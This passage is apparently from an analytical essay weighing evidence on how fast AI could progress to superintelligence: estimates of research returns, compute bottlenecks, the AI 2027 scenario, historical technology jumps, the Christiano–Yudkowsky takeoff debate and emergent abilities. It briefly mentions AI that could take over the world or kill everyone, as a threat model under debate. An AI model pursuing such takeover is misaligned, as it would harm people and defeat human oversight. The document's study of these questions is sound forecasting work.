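A low r does not rule out a fast takeoff either, because replacing human researchers could sharply increase research effort at the start. Suppose automation immediately makes research ten times faster, so the first doubling takes 0.45 months instead of 4.5. Even at r = 0.8, the first ten doublings would then take only 11 months. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate this initial speed-up separately from r, with medians of about eightfold for the speed-up and 1.2 for r. They think it more likely than not that three years of progress would fit into one year, but give only about a 20% chance of more than ten years'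 progress in less than one.

The model shows when the last stage of the argument would be fast, but it assumes that AI can already do a researcher's whole job, so it provides no evidence that pre-trained models will reach that point. It also describes efficiency, not intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls a growing number of equally able automated researchers a "labour explosion". Ord regards the model as a rough lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That is reasonable if they can succeed at this, but the superintelligence premise needs evidence that they can.

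### Ideas getting harder to find

The main evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with the progress it produced in computer chips, farming, medicine and other fields, and found that steady progress usually required ever more research. The United States had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. Thorstad uses these findings to argue that self-improvement would slow down.

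Ideas can become harder to find even when r is above 1. If growth has been steady, r is the number of times the technology doubled for each doubling of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, where productivity grows by only 1 or 2% a year, the same calculation gives between 0.2 and 0.4. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but on these figures a fully automated chip industry would have accelerated and a fully automated economy would not have, at least through research effort alone.

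Better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them, so progress in chips did not become explosive. The comparison shows how much depends on full automation. It also somewhat overstates the returns to chip research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that Bloom and his colleagues measured effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. If only the number of researchers grew, each doubling would produce less progress.

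### Estimates of r for AI

Researchers estimate r for AI software in much the same way. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly software efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew, and estimated r at 1 to 4. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put r for computer chess below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning.

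Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the newest estimate. Most earlier work measured the computing needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. Tadepalli therefore focuses on how quickly the computing needed to run a model has fallen for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, though he combines this with three estimates based on training. He finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07.

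| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The estimates are not independent, since several draw on the same fields, and they share weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field. If advances came from a neighbouring field that was growing faster, this count would understate the growth in effort and overstate r.

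A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that these studies attribute to researchers may have come from the extra experiments they could run, and in that case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Some improvements also work mainly at large scale. The transformer, for instance, gives much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues list errors in both directions and do not claim to know which are larger.

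Ho and Whitfill's central values average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting with a doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster after about a year and a half. They start from today's pace, so they leave out any initial jump.

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, but the usual form of the model keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The speed of the takeoff depends on λ as well as on r. If r stays at about 1.39 and λ is reduced to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes just under two years. If λ is 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years and about 24 doublings of efficiency, a 17-million-fold improvement that may well be physically impossible. An r above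 1 therefore supports the claim that progress would accelerate, but is not enough to show that a takeoff would happen within a year.

A commenter on the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* rightly worried that readers would mistake such estimates for strong evidence because they are presented formally. These models are most useful for showing which measurements would change the forecast. In Tadepalli's simulations, the most important measurement by far is the rate at which efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

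### Whether computing power would hold research back

The calculation so far leaves out Kelly's point that research takes experiments as well as thought. Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run, assuming that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person one day, so they could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ today. If the number of chips available for experiments did not grow, each automated researcher would have a tiny fraction of the chips a human researcher has now.

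Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will increase its ratio of computing to labour by σ%. Perfectly complementary inputs, such as left and right shoes, have a σ of zero. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

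Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for explosive growth depends on σ if the stock of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts. If that share is one half, r has to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling however many automated researchers there are. Explosive growth then requires β to be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find.

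They consider the last condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

To estimate σ, they used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this pattern, the basic version of the model estimates σ at 2.58. At that value, researchers and computing would be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

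Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to the size of the largest models, which have grown enormously. Although each unit of computing became cheaper, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. In this version they estimate σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra experiments, and the explosion would not happen.

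Data from the same companies and years thus lead to opposite answers, depending on what researchers are assumed to need computing for. Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The second fits better with what engineers know about scale, but its data are worse. For lack of better figures, they assume that research computing was always one third of training computing, which holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. A different constant ratio would have little effect on the result, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort it, because the estimate is meant to measure how companies traded experiments against researchers. The first version is also uncertain, because its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

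Better research methods could ease the shortage. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments one thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But a single improvement only postpones the limit. To escape it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones behave, for as long as the explosion lasted.

A ceiling on the speed of software progress may also be high. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could make software progress at most about 30 times faster. Growth could not become infinite, but a 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into 12 days. If σ is 0.5, the same formula limits the speed-up to twofold. The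 compute objection is therefore decisive only if σ is well below 1, and nobody has measured σ accurately enough to know whether it is.

### When AI can do only part of the work

The standard model starts once AI has replaced all human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops that assumption and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli objects to the standard model's treatment of the two as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

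In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines the outcome.

Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's data on how long a software task AI can complete and how long people took to do each task. He estimates that each time the length AI can handle doubles, it takes over about 60% of the work that still needed people. After three doublings, about 7% of the original work would remain. He attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power. These figures give returns of 3.45 for capability, well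 above 1, compared with the 1.07 for efficiency in the table.

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs across the published evidence. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It also leaves out the shortage of computing for experiments, because the model covers only the computing that runs automated researchers. The capability estimate assumes that AI research resembles METR's test tasks and that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. This is a strong assumption, because choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming.

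Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how useful each improvement in AI must be. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. In their model, progress accelerates without more people or computing if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort, which they put at about 1;
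- how strongly the index responds to better algorithms, about 6.5;
- how much each additional point on the index raises research effort.

The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has averaged at most about 9% per point since early 2025, even using an estimate from Anthropic's staff that is probably too high. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain acceleration over that period, although they think it is getting stronger.

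They also show how a bottleneck could end a real acceleration early. If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Likewise, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. An outside observer who saw rapid improvement for some months might reasonably conclude that an explosion had begun, even though the acceleration was about to end.

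An explosion could also be limited to narrow abilities, as in Chalmers's example of programming. With r well above 1, software could improve enormously while AI became little better at tasks that are hard to score. The result would not be superintelligence in the usual sense.

### The time each generation takes

Improvement is also continuous in these equations, so every discovery immediately makes all the automated researchers better. In practice, developers have to train a new model first, and a large training run can take three months or more. Under Ord's condition, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the wait between generations shrinks towards zero, which is impossible while computers need time to run software.

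Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In one of Ord's examples, the rate of improvement is A multiplied by its own logarithm. A system that starts at 2 then reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Even with a fixed wait of three months between generations, the total gain in a year would be 10,000-fold if each generation were ten times as capable as the last by some meaningful measure. Training takes too long for a takeoff in days that depends on new training runs, but it does not rule out a takeoff in a year or two.

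### AI 2027

The best-known attempt to turn such reasoning into a story with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) observes that the possibility of the scenario's fast takeoff may depend on whether better algorithms alone can drive an intelligence explosion. The forecast accompanying *AI 2027* divides the takeoff into four milestones and gives each a multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

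| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best programmers in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the thinking work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times |
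| Artificial superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

Multiplying the length of each stage by its research speed gives the amount of research the scenario assumes that stage requires. Five months at 5 to 25 times the human pace equals 2 to 10 years of human research. The next three months equal 6 to 63 years, and the final month 21 to 167. In total, the scenario fits about 30 to 240 years of research into nine months. This calculation separates two judgements that people can dispute independently: how much research superintelligence would take, and how much faster AI could do it.

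The later multipliers are the most doubtful. In Davidson's example with σ at 0.83, a shortage of computing limits the speed-up to about 30, which is enough for the superhuman AI researcher but far below 250 or 2,000. If the multiplier stayed at 30, the last two stages would take at least eleven months instead of four, and more than seven years at the upper end of the range. The *AI 2027* forecast therefore requires either that researchers and computing be better substitutes than in that example, or that automated researchers learn much more from each experiment.

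The most detailed published criticism, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal in June 2025, concerned an earlier part of the forecast, the arrival of the superhuman coder. One version of the forecast assumed that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the answer. The arithmetic supports the second objection. At that rate, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI can complete tasks of any length within 45 months, and it makes little difference whether it starts with tasks of one minute or one hour.

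One argument for some acceleration of this kind is that a person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a one-year project, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills than the earlier ones. But that argument does not lead to the 10% figure, and measurements of AI's current abilities cannot give much support to a forecast that hardly depends on them. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised their model.

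In December 2025 they replaced it with a new model, whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. This affects when the takeoff begins more than how fast it goes afterwards, which still depends on r, the supply of computing, and how much research superintelligence would require.

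## Past jumps in technology and evolution

Aschenbrenner expects a decade of AI progress in one year, and *AI 2027* fits at least 30 years of research into nine months. Such forecasts need less supporting evidence if other technologies have often made such jumps than if they almost never have.

### How often technologies have jumped

The fullest count of such leaps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which kept extending it until 2020. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If it has now reached 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, which the group counts as a 95-year jump. The group calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

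Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years' progress or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, because a single event can affect several trends.

| Measure | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of explosives for their weight | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
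| Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Height reached by a man-made object | Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 years |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | A new ceramic, 1987 | 140 years |
| Record airspeed | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 19 years |
| Rating of the best chess program | None from 1984 to 2018 | Under 10 years |

These proportions are too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched specifically for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about 90 suggestions, partly by asking on social media and searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they also offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. The researchers treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps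 are.

Even in this sample, trends averaged only about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. The rate for modern technology is probably higher, since most of the jumps came after 1800, when records also improved. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts puts the default chance of a jump around AGI quite low and finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

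But AI could change very quickly without a jump large enough for the study to count. Ten years of progress in one year is a nine-year jump by this method, just under the ten-year minimum, so the study doesn't show how often something like Aschenbrenner's takeoff has happened. Measuring jumps in years also makes it hard to compare slow and fast trends. In a technology that improves by 1% a year, a 100-year jump is a 2.7-fold improvement. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a two-year jump is a hundredfold increase.

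The speed premise also requires faster progress to last for a while, so changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to it than single leaps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that records rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the Fairey Delta 2, and then by 129 mph a year until 1965. Growth in the highest temperature at which superconductors work went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year.

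Technologies sometimes accelerate about tenfold, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's scenario requires. But an acceleration can end quickly. For example, the airspeed record an American spy plane set in 1976 still stands. None of these technologies did the research that improved it, so we can't infer from them whether AI would sustain its own acceleration.

### Thresholds and sudden effects

In 1919, aeroplanes made a 351-year jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, but records for aeroplane speed showed no jump of even ten years until 1956. Grace attributes the difference to aeroplanes' limited range. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gained both speed and range over the next 16 years, and when Alcock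 and Brown flew across, they averaged about four times the liners' record. The Atlantic record therefore rose all at once, after many years of gradual gains in aeroplane speed.

Someone watching the right trend can sometimes predict a jump like this. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling at thousands of miles an hour. An observer in the 1950s could have predicted that the first missile with enough range would far exceed the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. AI may have similar thresholds. A company might be unable to hand a whole project to a model until the model can work reliably for weeks, and then be able to hand over many projects at about the same time.

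Steady improvement in a technology can also lead to the sudden replacement of an older one. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, compares AI with engines in an essay quoted in Conffab's *Horses* (2025). In Jones's account, people invented steam engines around 1700 and improved them by about 20% a decade for 200 years, which compounds to a 38-fold improvement. This made no difference to horses for the first 120 years, but 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones concludes that "progress in engines was steady" but "equivalence to horses was sudden".

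Steady improvement can lead to a sudden switch. Suppose an engine costs 50% more than a horse for the same work, and each decade of improvement divides the engine's cost by 1.2. After one decade it costs 25% more than the horse, after two 4% more, and after three 13% less. A farmer who buys whichever is cheaper keeps using horses for over two decades and then switches, although the engine improved no faster in the third decade than in the first. Across a whole country, the change is more gradual if engines become cheaper than horses at widely separated times for different jobs, such as ploughing, haulage and city transport.

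The essay exaggerates how quickly engines replaced horses. American farms had about 19 million horses and mules in 1930 and about 8 million in 1950, a fall of nearly 60%. Numbers peaked in the late 1910s and took until around 1960 to fall by about 90%. The engine's progress was also less steady than it looks. Steam railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Cars, lorries and tractors replaced horses, and most of these used petrol or diesel engines, a different design that was much lighter for its power. The history therefore shows both a threshold and a new component.

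Chess is a clearer case because people and machines can be rated on the same scale. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes the essay's claim that programs gained about 50 rating points a year, and that grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against them in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. Those figures don't quite fit together. An expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so a complete reversal requires a gain of about 760 points, which would take 15 years at that rate. The 500 points gained in ten years would lower a grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%. Even so, steady progress changed the outcome of most games within a decade or so.

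Both examples support the speed premise only in part. They show that machines may replace people at a task soon after matching them, even if progress in the underlying technology does not accelerate. But a machine can be cheaper than a horse or better than a grandmaster without being superintelligent, and neither example is evidence that the next stage of AI will come faster than the last.

### From apes to humans

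A human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only about seven million years ago. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools from sticks and stones. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons grew by a similar factor from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, but without a comparable gain in power.

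Yudkowsky thinks that a small change took our ancestors across a threshold of generality. Evolution selected them for skill at tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities also worked for physics and engineering. Since natural selection could have added only a modest number of genes in the time available, he concludes that a small change in design can add a great many abilities at once. AI developers might come across a similar change.

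The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, and will adopt any simple change that makes those systems much more useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales shoot up overnight, but few companies would have missed such an easy gain.

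The history of technology gives Christiano some support. Grace found that jumps were much more common in features that are desirable but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The pattern may partly reflect which trends people suggested. Nuclear weapons are also an important exception, because they came from an enormous effort to make a more powerful bomb.

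The claim that developers optimise for usefulness is also only partly true. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text well, and nobody fully understands how this relates to usefulness. A large improvement that barely changes the model's predictions could therefore go unnoticed during pre-training, but companies have strong reasons to look for it afterwards.

Yudkowsky replies that Christiano explains why the human jump might not recur but gives no evidence of how AI will progress instead. Human intelligence shows that a design can produce a very wide range of abilities, regardless of how evolution found it. This is good evidence that a sudden gain in generality is possible, but weaker evidence that AI will have one, because engineers might find intermediate designs that evolution skipped.

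Culture complicates both readings, because most of the growth in human power came from people learning from one another and adding to what they learned. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and modern science a few centuries ago, without any further growth in the brain. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo therefore restates Christiano's claim to say that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. This claim depends on whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, which nobody can test directly.

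If culture was the decisive change, a large group of AI systems that can reliably build on one another's discoveries would be a closer parallel than a single more capable model. Language models learn from what people have written, so they start with much of human culture and will not repeat the long development from hand axes to physics.

The timescale of human evolution is very weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the seven million years of human evolution are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. The essay calls the comparison forced, and there is no reason to think that a year of AI research corresponds to any fixed number of years of evolution.

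### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Christiano argues that a crude version of a technology generally comes before a good one. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, he argues, someone will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build and would still be very profitable. If it is worth spending a certain sum on an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half as much six months earlier on a less capable one that could transform the world.

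Christiano therefore expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so what Christiano calls a "slow takeoff" would still be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

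Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a long online conversation. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier and slightly worse systems, but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. A system can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. He gives several examples:

- An hour before Fermi's nuclear reactor could sustain a reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power.
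- Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used mostly familiar techniques but played far better than earlier programs.
- AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, and the first AlphaFold was not.

Bitcoin is a weak example of a technological jump, because a currency becomes more useful as more people accept it, so one design can become far more widely used than others without being much better. AlphaFold fits both views. A cruder version came out two years earlier, consistent with Christiano's rule, but it had a much smaller effect, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

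Christiano answers that AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the trend, and that this happened because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had written some of the best programs. He expects fewer such leaps once companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars and have already made the easy improvements. AI Impacts found weak support for this in the Atlantic speed records, which rose more smoothly while passenger liners competed for the title of fastest ship. Yudkowsky responds that important inventions often come from the edge of a well-funded field. A lot of money can go into AI without much of it going into the approach that works.

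They also disagree about whether powerful AI would show up in economic output. Yudkowsky expects regulations to delay products such as self-driving cars, so output could grow at its usual rate until a superintelligence appears and kills everyone. If he is right about regulation, the absence of a four-year doubling in world output would not prove that the technology had jumped, so output would be a poor test of the speed premise.

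The "slow" and "fast" views of the speed of AI research are closer than those words suggest. Christiano argues that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, so capability will at first take about a year to double, not ten seconds. But he imagines that after AI first doubles the speed of research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Bottlenecks would eventually interrupt that pattern, but AI could still reach superintelligence very quickly on his view. He mainly denies that this would happen without warning.

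### What has happened since

In 2021 Christiano expected poor coding assistants and then gradually better ones. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double every year, which comes to less than $160 million after four doublings. Coding assistants did improve through a long series of releases, but revenue grew much faster than he expected. Anthropic's Claude Code, which went on sale in 2025, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by that December. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this, because he said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

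Christiano correctly predicted that investment in AI would rise rapidly, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. He also expected competitors to erode the unusually high prices charged by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to 75% in 2025. That increase counts slightly against his broader view, which relies on competition to stop anyone from getting far ahead.

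Christiano's and Yudkowsky's main forecasts remain open. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before AI could end the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if clearly due to AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Growth is still around 3%, which is what a sceptic about superintelligence would expect, and what Yudkowsky would expect until just before AI could end the world.

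After much searching, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear question they disagreed on: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, as Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind model had done it, and Christiano conceded. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. Google's and OpenAI's systems each scored 35 points out of 42 and failed only on problem 6, according to a blog post of the same title by Willison (2025).

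The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, since he gave it twice the probability Christiano did. Christiano said beforehand that losing might raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned, persuasively, that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous, because few people had invested in AI for proving theorems and there was almost no trend to extend. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result is better evidence that they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that progress comes in jumps.

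### Choosing which cases count

Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers one comparison with another. Yudkowsky often cites nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and human evolution, while Christiano prefers chess programs, computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution. Both have real examples, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which examples AI most resembles. Human evolution is the only example of anything reaching general intelligence, so nobody can calculate how often such a step is sudden.

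Whether a larger ship counts as a jump can depend on the trend used for comparison. AI Impacts found 11 jumps of at least ten years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth. A curve that accelerates towards infinity fits the same data with no such jumps. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve. The accelerating curve implied that ships would become infinitely large around the late 1860s, but nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

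A trend can also look smooth only because someone found the right measure afterwards. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year but can be measured only roughly. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a slightly better test score, while the year it rises from 66 to 200, society is transformed, although the rate of improvement is the same. To forecast the transformation, people would have needed to know both the scale and the score at which AI would transform society. People had a smooth measure of how well early language models predicted text, but could not say which score would make the models useful.

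## Observed progress from pre-trained models toward general ability

The smooth measure of how well a language model predicts text is its loss. At each point in a test passage, developers note the probability p that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. The higher those probabilities, the lower the loss. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one:

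loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The 1.69 remains because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty what a writer will put next.

For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. This means the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next fragment rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

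Such predictions of loss have held over many factors of ten, which helps to explain why companies have spent so much on larger models. But the formula doesn't predict whether a model can write a working program or prove a theorem. The loss averages over everything in the text, from spelling to the last step of a proof, so a small fall could accompany a large gain in a rare and valuable skill, or no gain. Aschenbrenner's forecast would need a comparable law that links loss to ability, and nobody has found one.

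### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do simple arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If abilities arrive this way, a model could be one step away from an important skill without showing any sign of it.

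Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer, and each larger model is somewhat more likely to get any given digit right. If the digits are independent, the results are:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
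|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Scores improve steadily when a test gives credit for each digit, but when it accepts only the complete answer, they stay near zero for the first three models and then climb steeply. In one large collection of tests, Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

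This helps explain the jumps, but the first few models are still useless to someone who needs the whole number, while the last is very useful. Later work also found jumps that better scoring did not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable curve in only 39% of the cases they examined.

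A falling loss is therefore a good reason to expect a model to improve, but a poor guide to which abilities will improve. Finding out whether pre-trained models are approaching general ability requires testing their abilities directly.

### What critics thought was missing

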